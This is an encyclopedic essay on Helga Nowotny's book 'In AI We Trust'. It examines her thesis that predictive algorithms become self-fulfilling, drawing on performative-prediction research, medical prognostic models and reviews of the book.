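# Helga Nowotny's "In AI We Trust" (2021): predictive algorithms and the illusion of control

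## The book, its author and the work it grew from

*In AI We Trust: Power, Illusion and Control of Predictive Algorithms* is a book by the Austrian sociologist Helga Nowotny, published by Polity Press in September 2021. It is about predictive algorithms, programs that find patterns in past data and use them to estimate how likely a future event or action is, often for one named person. Nowotny argues that people turn to such programs to gain control over the future, but lose some of that control when they start to act in line with the predictions. The book centres on what Nowotny (2021) calls the paradox of prediction, which is that predictions are about the future yet change how people behave in the present.

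Nowotny trained in law and then in sociology. She is professor emerita at ETH Zurich in science and technology studies, which examines how researchers work and how societies take up what they produce. She was a founding member of the European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research, and its president from March 2010 to December 2013. The Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna counts her among the most influential institution builders in European research in its notice of a lecture she gave in June 2021 under the book's title.

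Both halves of this career influenced the book. Her presidency took her to meetings of the World Economic Forum, where technology executives and AI researchers discussed risks but, as she recalls, offered few solutions. The book also takes a premise from her discipline, the study of science and technology, which holds that a technology never changes a society from outside and on its own, because people select it, adapt it and build markets around it. If so, any power predictive algorithms have over people must come partly from the people themselves.

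### Time and uncertainty

The book joins two older lines of work. One goes back to *Eigenzeit* (1989), a study of social time whose title means roughly "one's own time". In it, Nowotny argued that the line between present and future was dissolving. Science and technology kept creating options that people had to choose among and fit into their lives straight away, so much of what had seemed to belong to a distant future became part of the present. She called this denser, longer present the "extended present". In 2017 she returned to the subject in "Eigenzeit. Revisited", which considered how digital devices allowed people to be present on a screen while physically far away.

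The other line is uncertainty, which Nowotny argued people should embrace in *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (2015). In *In AI We Trust*, this interest leads her to computer models of complex systems such as the climate. These systems are non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes and a small disturbance can have a large effect. Nowotny values the models, which can in principle identify the tipping points at which a system changes state. But their results need interpretation, and people often don't question them further because they assume the results are scientifically objective.

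Nowotny's work on time and her work on uncertainty come together in the subject of prediction. In her work on time, she argues that the future reaches into the present. A predictive algorithm is an unusually direct case of this, because it puts a particular future in front of someone who has a decision to make. Her work on uncertainty adds a value judgement, that a life without uncertainty would be poorer. A reader can accept the claim about time and still doubt this judgement, since someone waiting for a medical result may reasonably want less uncertainty.

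Nowotny presented the book's core argument before the pandemic, in a lecture in Uppsala in February 2020. She argued that people seek control through predictive algorithms and give some of it up by conforming to them. She took an outline to Polity early that summer, wrote the book during several lockdowns and signed the acknowledgements in January 2021.

COVID-19 complicated Nowotny's thesis about the power of predictions. Experts had long expected a pandemic, though nobody could say when or where it would start. Governments were still unprepared. Nowotny does not blame faulty algorithms or a lack of data, because epidemiological models and ordinary statistical reasoning had been enough to give a warning, which went unheeded. She contrasts this with how readily people follow forecasts about their shopping or their health, and concludes that one must always see predictions in context, since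 people ignore some and follow others blindly. A prediction does not influence behaviour merely by existing, so any account of its power has to explain why people believe one forecast and disregard another.

### What is in the book

The book has a long introduction and five chapters. In the first, "Life in the Digital Time Machine", Nowotny considers digitalisation alongside the Anthropocene, the epoch in which human activity reshapes the planet, and asks what happens to the open future, the idea that the future is not fixed and that people can partly shape it. "Welcome to the Mirror World" covers people's digital counterparts and the anxieties about identity that come from living among them; openDemocracy's review essay *The "future needs wisdom"* interprets the mirror as an image of a society that cannot stop looking at itself. The third chapter, "The Quest for Public Happiness and the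 Narrative of Progress", is about the weakening belief in progress and about happiness, which Nowotny thinks has turned from a collective state into an individual goal. In "Future Needs Wisdom" she discusses the eighteenth-century states that began to govern by statistics, and argues that an ethics of AI needs more than a checklist. The last chapter, "Disruption", covers the pandemic and its effects on work, and ends with self-domestication, the hypothesis that humans tamed themselves as they evolved and learned to value cooperation.

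The first edition is a 200-page hardback. A Spanish translation, *La fe en la inteligencia artificial*, came out in 2022. Matthes & Seitz published Sabine Wolf's German translation, *Die KI sei mit euch*, in 2023, with a new preface on GPT-4. Polity published the paperback in September 2024.

The book is a personal essay. Nowotny draws on history and sociology, visits to robotics laboratories, conversations with complexity scientists in Vienna and regular stays in Singapore, where she found a government planning for a digital future more thoroughly than any other she had seen. She reports no experiments or surveys of her own. The phrase "future needs wisdom" is the last line of a haiku she wrote on a flight home, dissatisfied with the one an AI had composed for her discussion group at a conference. Patel reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Reboot AI with human values*, which called it a "fascinating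 and timely meditation".

Nowotny wrote the book partly out of impatience with the existing literature. Most books on AI struck her as either enthusiastic or fatalistic, and also as hurried and lacking in history. In the Spanish edition, she compares reading them to wandering in a maze full of dead ends. Books on transhumanism, the hope of leaving the body and its limits behind, seemed to her more like a labyrinth, with a single path leading to a centre where machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. She found one way out in digital humanism, a movement whose adherents want the design of algorithms to start from human values.

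The form leaves some empirical claims vague. Nowotny writes much of the argument in the first person plural (we trust, we crave certainty, we follow blindly), but she seldom says how many people this "we" covers or how strongly the description fits them. She also finished the text almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the algorithms she has in mind mostly score, sort and recommend.

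### What a predictive algorithm does

In an essay presenting the book in *The Montréal Review* (2021), Nowotny writes that an algorithm is "nothing mysterious" and, in its simplest form, is a set of rules for a calculation or for solving some other problem. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, her overview of the argument, she says that three things together make the present situation new: an enormous amount of accessible data, algorithms that learn from the data and can partly devise their own rules, and computing power on an unprecedented scale.

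An online bookshop is a simple example of how the ingredients combine. The shop records what millions of customers looked at and bought. A learning program uses this record to guess each past customer's next purchase, compares the guess with what the customer bought, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It does this a vast number of times, which is why computing power matters. When a customer signs in, the program applies the finished numbers to that customer's history to estimate the probability that they will buy each title on sale, and the shop displays the titles with the highest probabilities.

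Suppose the figure for a certain cookbook is 8 per cent. If the program is accurate, about eight in a hundred customers with similar records buy the book. The figure does not explain why they buy it. It is also an extrapolation, so it holds only as long as customers behave roughly as they did when the shop collected its data.

Nowotny stresses both limits. She writes that even the most sophisticated neural networks only detect regularities in past data, and she agrees with the computer scientist Judea Pearl that real intelligence requires a grasp of cause and effect, including the ability to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This is a fair description of the bookshop's program. It is much more open to dispute as a claim about neural networks in general, but the argument about prediction does not depend on that broader claim.

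Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go and have predicted how proteins fold, but Nowotny observes that these are well-defined domains with rules. When the forecast concerns social behaviour, she sees a change in the people who receive it. They begin to attribute to the algorithm agency, an ability to choose and act, and far more knowledge than it has.

### Statistics, oracles and the single person

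To explain why this happens, Nowotny borrows a comparison from the sociologist Elena Esposito, with whom she was in contact while writing. The statistics that European states developed from the eighteenth century on describe populations. According to Mager's (2023) account of the book in *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, officials sorted people by age, sex, origin, religion or criminal record, and used the figures for taxation and public hygiene. From such figures, a town can estimate how many of its inhabitants will fall ill next winter, but not which ones.

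A predictive algorithm seems to forecast what will happen to particular, named people. Esposito (2021) argues in *Digitale Prognose* that machine learning uses almost exactly the same tools as statistics but resembles the divination of ancient societies, because it gives indications about a single event or individual rather than about averages and general trends. Nowotny gives the example of diviners in ancient China, who held the shoulder blades of cattle or the shells of turtles over a fire and read in the cracks the future of the person who had come to ask.

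The likeness also concerns the nature of the future. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, explains in a response to one of Esposito's lectures that people in the ancient world thought the future already existed and was known to the gods, though not to most humans. In an abstract for a seminar at AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, Esposito describes the modern view that nobody can know the future because it does not exist yet and depends on what people do and expect now. The promise of predictive algorithms is that the future can be known in advance, which recalls the ancient view.

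The cookbook's 8 per cent came from other people's purchases. Mager makes the general point that such probabilities are calculated over groups, rest on correlations and need not have anything to do with the individual case. Turning a group figure into a personal one is not new, since any doctor with a table of survival rates can do it for a patient. Algorithms therefore differ from statistics in how the forecast reaches people and what they do with it, rather than in the mathematics. A shop's customer, for example, sees a recommendation with her name on it but not the group it was calculated from. Esposito does not claim a mathematical difference either, and grants that the tools are nearly identical.

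Esposito draws a more hopeful lesson from this than Nowotny does. In a later article, Esposito and colleagues (2023) list three problems with probabilistic forecasts: they influence what they forecast, they don't apply to individuals, and they are opaque. They argue that algorithmic forecasting turns all three into opportunities. Their example is medicine, where the most useful forecast lets a doctor intervene in the future it describes.

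Nowotny treats the personal address mainly as a source of unearned trust. She suggests that people are at ease with messages that come to them as individuals, whereas a "system" feels like an external force. This may explain the odd combination of trusting the algorithm and distrusting the digital system that produces it. People also easily forget that a forecast about themselves is only a probability. The mathematics makes it seem objective, and the algorithm's obscure inner workings add to its authority, until people feel that the algorithm knows them better than they know themselves. Nowotny also believes that people want certainty so badly that even bad news comes as a relief, because at least they know what will happen.

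Nowotny puts the central step as a question ("Might it not be, I wondered") and offers no evidence that predictions persuade people by addressing them personally. The pandemic fits the idea, since the neglected warnings concerned whole populations, but it fits other explanations equally well. For example, preparing for a pandemic costs governments far more money than following a book recommendation costs a reader. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same risk figure, presented to one as a fact about people like them and to the other as a forecast about each of them personally, and comparing how much each group changed its behaviour.

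## How a prediction can bring about what it predicts

Nowotny cares about trust in forecasts because of what people do once they have one. Her central argument has six steps:

1. A predictive algorithm extrapolates from past data, and its results are only probabilities.
2. People forget this, and credit the algorithm with superior knowledge and with agency.
3. They adapt their behaviour to what it predicts.
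4. By adapting, they help to make the prediction come true.
5. The success of the prediction feels like control over the future, although following it has narrowed their choices.
6. A society that lives this way stops treating the future as open.

Nowotny's paradox of prediction is that people gain control by using AI but also lose it. She attributes the loss to performativity, the power of AI to make people act as it predicts. The gain and the loss are compatible because a person can have more control in one respect and less in another. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app arrives sooner but doesn't learn the way. The loss is easy to miss because a prediction that people fulfilled by acting on it looks the same as one that would have come true anyway.

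### The older ideas behind the argument

Nowotny thinks sociologists have long known the mechanism and should now apply it to algorithms. She goes back to a sentence W. I. Thomas published in 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." In 1948 Robert K. Merton developed this into the self-fulfilling prophecy, which he illustrated with a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and its depositors hurry to withdraw their money. Since a bank lends out most of what it takes in, it cannot pay everyone at once, and it collapses. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, notes that the bank was fictitious and that Merton's main application was to racial discrimination.

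Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, which is hard to check when the prediction is a probability. The rumour about the bank was plainly false when it began, but one person's failure to find a job is consistent with a forecast of either 20 or 40 per cent. To tell whether an algorithm's predictions are self-fulfilling, researchers need many cases and some idea of what would have happened without the algorithm.

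In discussing performativity, Nowotny refers to the philosophers J. L. Austin and Judith Butler, who studied how an utterance can itself be an act, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". Sociologists later applied the idea to economic models. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes Donald MacKenzie's three grades of performativity. It is generic if people merely use a model, effective if using the model changes their behaviour, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the world comes to resemble the model. The standard example of Barnesian performativity is a formula for pricing stock options that "made itself true" because traders adopted it.

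The paper claims that machine-learning systems in use are at least effective. Nowotny's fourth step requires them to be Barnesian, which is a stronger claim, because a forecast can also change behaviour in a way that makes it fail. If drivers hear that a motorway will be jammed and take other roads, the jam may never form. The idea of performativity gives no reason to expect such self-defeating predictions to be rarer than self-fulfilling ones.

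The idea of an open future in the last step comes from the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who argued that Europeans' sense of time changed between about 1750 and 1850, as past experience stopped being a reliable guide to what they could expect. Before then, Nowotny writes, most people believed that God, the gods or destiny had settled the future. People therefore acquired the belief in an open future at a certain time, and could lose it again. Nowotny fears that self-fulfilling prophecies will multiply until the future appears fixed, and that people will then stop imagining how things could be otherwise. She cannot mean that algorithms will literally fix what happens, because she holds that a completely predictable world is unattainable.

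### Two illusions of control

In psychology, "illusion of control" already had another meaning, from experiments Ellen Langer published in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known of them. Langer offered office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers chose their own card, and 26 were given a card matching one that somebody in the first group had chosen. Just before the draw, Langer asked what they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been given one. Langer concluded that choosing had made people expect to win more often than the odds warranted.

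The office workers in Langer's study could not affect the draw, but they overestimated what their own actions could do. Nowotny's illusion is almost the opposite mistake, because people overlook the effect their behaviour does have on the outcome. For example, someone buys a book because a shop recommended it, then marvels at how well the shop knows her. She mistakes knowing the future for mastering it, and overlooks that she brought about the purchase herself.

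Later tests have also cast doubt on Langer's finding. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate this line of work in four experiments and failed each time. In 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it seemed to, participants had picked options they already believed were luckier. In the original lottery, people may have asked a higher price for a card they had chosen because they liked the player on it, or because they dreaded seeing it win after they had sold it.

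These failures do not weaken Nowotny's argument, which does not depend on lottery tickets, but they mean that she cannot use Langer's work to support it. What Clark and Wohl call predictive control is closer to her argument. Gamblers who have no influence over a game may interpret a run of losses as a sign that a win is due, and so feel less subject to chance. A forecast gives these gamblers a feeling of control, as Nowotny supposes, but they invented the forecast themselves.

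### A jobseeker's score

A prediction can come true without being the right one, as an invented example shows. An employment agency has 1,000 clients with identical prospects. Of those given a training course and a counsellor, 40 per cent find work within six months, compared with 20 per cent of those without this support. A program gives each client a score, the estimated probability of finding work. Since support is expensive, the agency refuses it to anyone who scores below 25 per cent.

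If the program gives everyone a 40 per cent chance of finding work, they all receive support and 400 find work, as predicted. If it gives everyone a 20 per cent chance, nobody receives support and 200 find work, again as predicted. An auditor who compares scores with results would pass both versions because both are accurate, even though 200 more people find work under the first.

Now the agency reverses its rule and supports only clients who score below 25 per cent. Clients who score 40 per cent get no help, and half as many find work as the program predicted. Clients who score 20 per cent get help, and twice as many find work as predicted. In both cases, the prediction turns out wrong because the agency acted on it.

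| The agency's rule | Score | Support | Clients who find work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse support below 25% | 40% | Yes | 40% | Fulfils itself |
| Refuse support below 25% | 20% | No | 20% | Fulfils itself |
| Support only below 25% | 40% | No | 20% | Defeats itself |
| Support only below 25% | 20% | Yes | 40% | Defeats itself |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Their opening example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when someone acts on that model. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution as given, whereas here it depends on θ. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would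 have a lower average error on D(θ), the data that its use produces, so retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

The agency's original rule has two stable points, 20 and 40 per cent, and a program that starts from either score will find it confirmed by fresh data. The reversed rule has no stable point, so a program that begins with 40 per cent observes a success rate of 20, adopts 20 as its new score, then observes 40, and keeps alternating between the two. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on outcomes. The agency's threshold breaks the second condition, since moving a client's score from 24 to 26 per cent doubles or halves the chance of a job. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has since extended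 guarantees of stability to many more problems, and describes classical learning algorithms as "naturally equilibrating" in such settings.

A feedback loop can settle on a bad outcome. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error achievable once the model's own effect on outcomes is counted. Suppose the agency measures error as the squared difference between the score and the result, with 1 for a job and 0 for none. An accurate score of 40 per cent then has an average error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and an accurate score of 20 per cent has an average error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The error is lower at 20 per cent only because an outcome closer to certainty is easier to predict. The 20 per cent score is therefore optimal in this technical sense, even though only 200 clients find work under it instead of 400.

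A coin example in the same paper shows a more gradual pull towards certainty. Suppose a coin would otherwise land heads 70 per cent of the time, but each percentage point by which the predicted chance of heads exceeds 50 raises the true chance by a tenth of a point. By the paper's formulas, the stable prediction is about 72.2 per cent, which is also the true chance once the model is in use. The prediction with the lowest error is 75 per cent, although the true chance is then only 72.5. Exaggerating lowers the error because it pushes the coin towards heads and makes it more predictable. A developer who aims for accuracy alone may likewise do better by making people more predictable than by understanding them. Nowotny does not make this point, but it supports her worry better than anything about human gullibility does.

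*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same problem in general form. It shows that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such predictors are valuable. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticizes this whole literature for treating performativity as a technical problem with an equilibrium as its solution, and calls for continuous institutional engagement instead. The criticism is fair in the case of the employment agency, because both of its scores are equilibria and somebody has to decide on other grounds which one the agency should aim for.

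### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that hospitals face a version of the agency's problem. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats patients who gain nothing from the therapy and withholds it from those who would benefit.

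Suppose, using invented numbers, that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast ones lived six months. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast tumours falls to 25 per cent. The gap between the groups widens from 20 to 35 points, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Statisticians call this ability discrimination and usually measure it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not.

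Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start to use it, and as harmful if some group of patients then fares worse. They prove that a model can be both, in a simple setting with two groups of patients where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a treatment helps everybody and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC rises whichever policy they followed before. The change harms patients with a poor outlook if everyone used to get the treatment, but helps patients with a good outlook if nobody did. A model's accuracy on historical records doesn't guarantee either result.

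They also consider calibration, which means that among patients with a score of, for example, 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If the agency in the jobseeker example used to support everyone, its old records show a success rate of 40 per cent, so a score of 20 per cent would not have been well calibrated then. The damage can be seen by comparing the score with the old data, but not with the new data, because those match the score.

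In a 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues call the opposite case "beneficial self-defeating". Doctors who give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack will prevent some of the attacks, and the model's discrimination may fall as a result. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then abandon a model that was saving lives. They argue that the best safeguard is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares the outcomes of both groups' patients.

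The paper uses proofs and simulations, so it shows that harmful models of this kind are possible under ordinary medical conditions, but not how many hospitals use one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case much like the jobseekers'. Doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below the threshold, and their survival may worsen because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out because no such patient is treated with it.

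### Testing the premises

Some predictions do not affect what they predict. Nowotny lists weather forecasts among the uses of predictive algorithms, and a forecast of rain does not make it rain. The entry *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes Merton's remark that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. When a prediction has no influence on the outcome, D(θ) in the notation of Perdomo and colleagues is the same for every θ, and performative prediction reduces to ordinary prediction.

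Nowotny can reply with her distinction between rule-based domains and social behaviour. Weather is unlike a board game, but forecasts don't affect it, just as they don't affect the comet. However, the same event can include both things that forecasts affect and things that they don't. A hurricane warning can greatly reduce the number of deaths without changing the wind, so a forecast of casualties can influence its own outcome even though a forecast of the storm cannot.

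The pandemic shows that people may not act even on a prediction about human affairs. This is consistent with Nowotny's argument if she means that predictions fulfil themselves when people follow them, which is how she usually words it. She traces the paradox partly to the mismatch between an abstract equation and a human belief that "may or may not be strong enough" to make people act. This concession is sensible, but the third step still lacks a rule for when people will adapt. She adds that people look to what others are doing, especially in threatening circumstances, and that this increases the power of algorithms. The same habit could also explain why governments did nothing while other governments did nothing. Moreover, acting on the warnings would have meant trying to prove them wrong, since a warning succeeds when the disaster it predicts does not happen.

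Experiments on the second and third steps have begun to appear. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A player can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds a guaranteed sum, which was one dollar in these experiments, and the second holds a larger prize if a predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone. When participants believed that an AI system was predicting them, the odds that they would give up the dollar were 3.39 times as high as with a random mechanism (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Letting them interact with the system beforehand made no significant difference.

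This is good evidence that people adjust to a prediction they have only heard about, but weaker evidence that they are under an illusion. Philosophers have long disagreed about the right choice in Newcomb's problem, and a player who trusts the predictor has a reason to leave the dollar. The game also rewards people for being predictable, which everyday forecasts seldom do. A further study, across a range of scenarios, counts against Nowotny's view that algorithms owe their influence to a special authority. Participants gave up the sure reward in 10.6 per cent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's.

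The jobseeker example presents a more serious problem, because almost nobody in it needs to believe the prediction. Clients may never see their scores, and a client who sees one and thinks it absurd will still go without support. The agency's rule makes the prediction come true without the second and third steps. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: somebody finds it credible, somebody employs it, the surrounding system is sensitive to how they employ it, and the predicted outcome occurs. The prediction has to be credible to whoever uses it, which for the agency means the managers who adopted the program. Their staff can apply the threshold without sharing the managers' confidence.

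Nowotny allows for this when she warns that people depend more on algorithms once institutions begin to align themselves with the predictions, often without noticing the unintended consequences. But she treats it as an addition to her account of trust, and the two mechanisms call for different remedies. When a prediction comes true because people believe it, it helps to remind them that a forecast is only a probability. Understanding this does not help a jobseeker, who needs the agency to change its rule or hear an appeal.

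The fifth step is too strong as a general statement. Nowotny partly concedes this when she writes that algorithmic predictions can help people cope with uncertainty and "at least partly, give us back some control". The patient who learns of a high risk of a heart attack and takes a drug to lower it has gained control. Rona-Tas (2020), in *Predicting the Future*, agrees with Nowotny that algorithms mechanically project the past onto the future, but insists that "we predict the future to change it". On this view, self-defeating forecasts are often the useful ones, and the feeling of control is an illusion only for people who comply with a forecast they could have resisted. People can resist a forecast only if they have the means. The agency's managers can choose between a future with 200 people in work and one with 400, a choice their clients don't have.

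The remaining claim is that many fulfilled predictions lead to a society that no longer regards its future as open. The Newcomb experiments come closest to this claim in their title, but they measured single choices about small rewards. A proper test would follow people who live with many predictions, and comparable people who do not, over several years, and check whether the first group comes to consider fewer possible careers, treatments or policies.

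## What Nowotny proposes and what reviewers made of it

Nowotny's proposals respond to two diagnoses that are about more than prediction. She thinks people now live alongside digital copies of themselves, in what she calls a mirror world. She also thinks the story of steady progress, which used to give people a sense of where they were heading, is broken.

### The mirror world and the broken story

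Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar at St. John's School of Theology and Seminary in Minnesota, lists the components of the mirror world in her review of the book: smart devices, radio tags on objects, avatars, games, virtual reality and social media. People use these counterparts to decide what to do in the physical world, which extends their reach. People lose privacy, since a copy stays useful only as long as something keeps recording the original. Patel highlights Nowotny's question of why anyone monitors faces, locations, genomes and other biometric data.

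Nowotny also worries about identity, because people can no longer tell whether the self they see in the mirror is authentic or fabricated. This anxiety bears on her argument about prediction because a profile built from past clicks shows a woman who she has been, and if she accepts it as who she is, she has a reason to go on behaving the same way. Patel illustrates the anxiety with news reports from September 2021 about research on image-sharing sites and the mental health of teenage girls. That example fits the argument less closely, since a girl can suffer from comparing herself with pictures of other people without having a digital counterpart or receiving any forecast.

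The story of progress is older, and Nowotny describes its modern version as a belief that science and technology would keep the economy growing, that growth would bring a better future, and that planners had the process under control. According to Herzfeld, Nowotny traces the story from its early concern with the means of survival to today's dream of a perfect body, a sharper mind and near-immortality. Nowotny calls the story broken because it "cannot change tack" when faced with a seemingly insuperable problem. In a passage Patel quotes, she also asks what progress means to American working-class men if half of them earn less than their fathers did at the same age.

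These complaints are separate, because a story that cannot change direction would be a poor guide even if everyone had grown richer, and unequal gains would be unfair even if the direction were right. In the Complexity Science Hub interview *Wisdom is what our future needs* (2026), Nowotny nonetheless credits the past 400 years with immense advances in health, longevity and well-being. She says humanity has never had so many means of shaping a better world, yet fails to use them.

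Mager links this story to algorithms through the belief that technology drives society and solves its problems. That belief grew with the economic expansion of the later eighteenth century, and Mager is convinced by Nowotny's argument that it now takes the form of trust in algorithmic prediction. On this reading, people who no longer expect a better future can at least hope to know what will happen.

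In her closing chapter, Nowotny extends the term "self-domestication" from human evolution to people who adapt themselves to their machines. Herzfeld takes her to mean that we domesticate our own species, and risk losing critical judgement and agency, when we let algorithms determine our behaviour.

The comparison is less gloomy than it sounds, because the evolutionary hypothesis links taming with cooperation. Adapting to a machine can also be harmless, as when a clerk learns to enter dates in the format a program accepts. Nowotny is warning about a more serious kind of adaptation, as when a doctor stops forming an opinion before looking at the score, but she leaves herself little room to distinguish the two. Herzfeld observes that most of the chapter is about the pandemic and reads like an appendix, and that the main thesis returns only in the last few pages.

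### Accepting uncertainty, understanding causes

Nowotny's proposals can be tested on the invented employment agency, which refuses support to anyone who scores below 25 per cent. If a proposal can guide a decision, managers at the agency who follow it should do something they would not otherwise have done.

Her most general demand is for the courage to embrace an uncertain future. It asks everyone for a change of attitude, so the managers could comply by admitting that nobody's future is certain and still refuse a client the training course. In a later book, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* ("The future needs wisdom"), Nowotny directs the demand at politicians. She recalls that they pressed for clear answers during the pandemic, when an honest scientist could only admit ignorance or say "yes, under the following conditions". A minister who accepted uncertainty would ask for the conditions along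 with the answer, and would fund basic research over long periods without insisting on results the economy can use quickly. Outsiders can see whether a ministry does these things.

People can embrace uncertainty and still prepare for it. In the Complexity Science Hub interview, Nowotny describes getting her glider licence as a teenager. The pilot has to release the steel cable at exactly the right moment, and although the risk never goes away, pilots can learn to prepare for it.

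The demand for understanding as well as prediction is more useful to the agency. openDemocracy's reviewer applies it to the effective reproduction number, the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the virus. Epidemiologists infer this number from deaths and from admissions to hospitals and intensive care. It can show that an epidemic is growing, but it cannot explain why some people refuse a vaccine or a mask, which a government needs to know for its measures to work. The reviewer also calls the number a societal convention rather than a natural fact. That is too strong, since people infect one another at some average rate whether or not anyone can measure it well.

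For the agency, understanding causes means finding out how many clients get jobs with support and how many get jobs without it. The difference shows how much refusing support reduces clients' chances of getting a job, which the score does not measure. Nowotny does not describe how to obtain such figures. The randomised trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals would produce them, but the agency would have to withhold support from some clients during the trial. The managers would still have to decide how much money an extra job is worth, but they would know they were making that decision.

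### Ethics and the humanities

Nowotny objects that current efforts to put ethical principles into AI reduce ethics to a checklist. Her reason, in a passage that openDemocracy quotes, is that policy decisions usually trade off several aims that often can't be measured on a common scale, whereas a machine-learning system ultimately maximises a single quantity, using criteria with explicit weights. She writes that such systems "do not tolerate ambiguity".

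Patel uses work by the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller to explain why "explainability", the demand that an AI system reach its decisions transparently, does not remove the difficulty. Committee members can agree on a policy for different reasons without saying which aim comes first, but an algorithm's designers have to say. Patel's example is the algorithm that predicted British pupils' exam results from past data in 2020, and the furore over the bias built into it.

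Nowotny treats the loss of ambiguity as a reason for caution, but making weights explicit also lets outsiders object to them. The book mentions the algorithm of Austria's public employment service, AMS. Mager, who has studied it, writes that it sorted jobseekers into three groups with different levels of support, and that this led to discrimination against women and people with health impairments, among others. Reducing a complicated life to a score also changed the counsellors' work. These faults are serious, but a critic can find and challenge a rule in a program more easily than a counsellor's unspoken habit of offering women fewer courses.

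Herzfeld agrees with Nowotny about checklists but complains that she offers little alternative. The complaint is justified, and checklists may deserve more credit than either gives them. In the preface to the German edition, Nowotny recalls how long people took to regard industrial machines as reasonably safe, and lists the safety rules and approval procedures that now cover road traffic, aviation and new medicines. Such procedures are largely checklists. Adding an item that required the agency to compare outcomes for similar clients with and without support would expose the fault in its threshold.

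Nowotny also wants AI developers to draw on the humanities and cultural heritage. In an example from openDemocracy, the historian Sara Silverstein argues that the best protection against pandemics is to improve living and working conditions, such as housing, schooling and access to health care. According to the reviewer, pandemic control focused on these conditions in the first half of the twentieth century, then shifted to individuals and their behaviour once antibiotics and similar treatments made infectious diseases seem controllable. A team that knew this history might ask a model about overcrowded housing as well as about who is likely to break the rules.

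Herzfeld asks how an AI program can embrace ambiguity without losing its usefulness. The ambiguity probably belongs in the discussion among the people who choose the program's goal, not in the program itself. Nowotny moves in this direction in a later article, *Bringing back friction* (2025), where she calls for a "humanistic culture of AI interdisciplinarity" in which people take time to reconsider shared goals and acknowledge conflicts, instead of giving in to the promise of a frictionless world run by automated efficiency. She admits that too much friction can cause havoc.

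Herzfeld also asks whose cultural heritage the programs should embody. She supports the question by claiming that most current programs train only on English text. Large language models in fact train on many languages, but English does dominate their data, and her question is still valid. Nowotny came to ask nearly the same thing in the German preface, where she wonders which human values should serve as a binding compass and for whom they are valid. In *Digital Humanism*, she traces some of the tensions in the idea of a human-centred AI to existing inequalities and to divergent economic, social and political interests. If interests diverge, appealing to "human values" cannot settle whose values a program should follow.

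The practical part of the proposal holds up despite this objection. In *Zukunft braucht Weisheit*, Nowotny writes that the greatest obstacle for interdisciplinary teams is often defining a research question that every member can contribute to. A laboratory that took her advice would therefore bring in historians and philosophers before deciding what to build, rather than hire them to review a finished product.

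### Data, cathedrals and care

According to Patel, Nowotny regards data as a social good rather than a commodity that owners can control through property rights. The pandemic convinced her that people had grossly underestimated how much depends on access to good data and on whether different institutions' data are compatible. In the German preface she adds that no university has the computing capacity or data to check the safety measures that large corporations announce. A law giving independent researchers access to company data would apply her idea directly.

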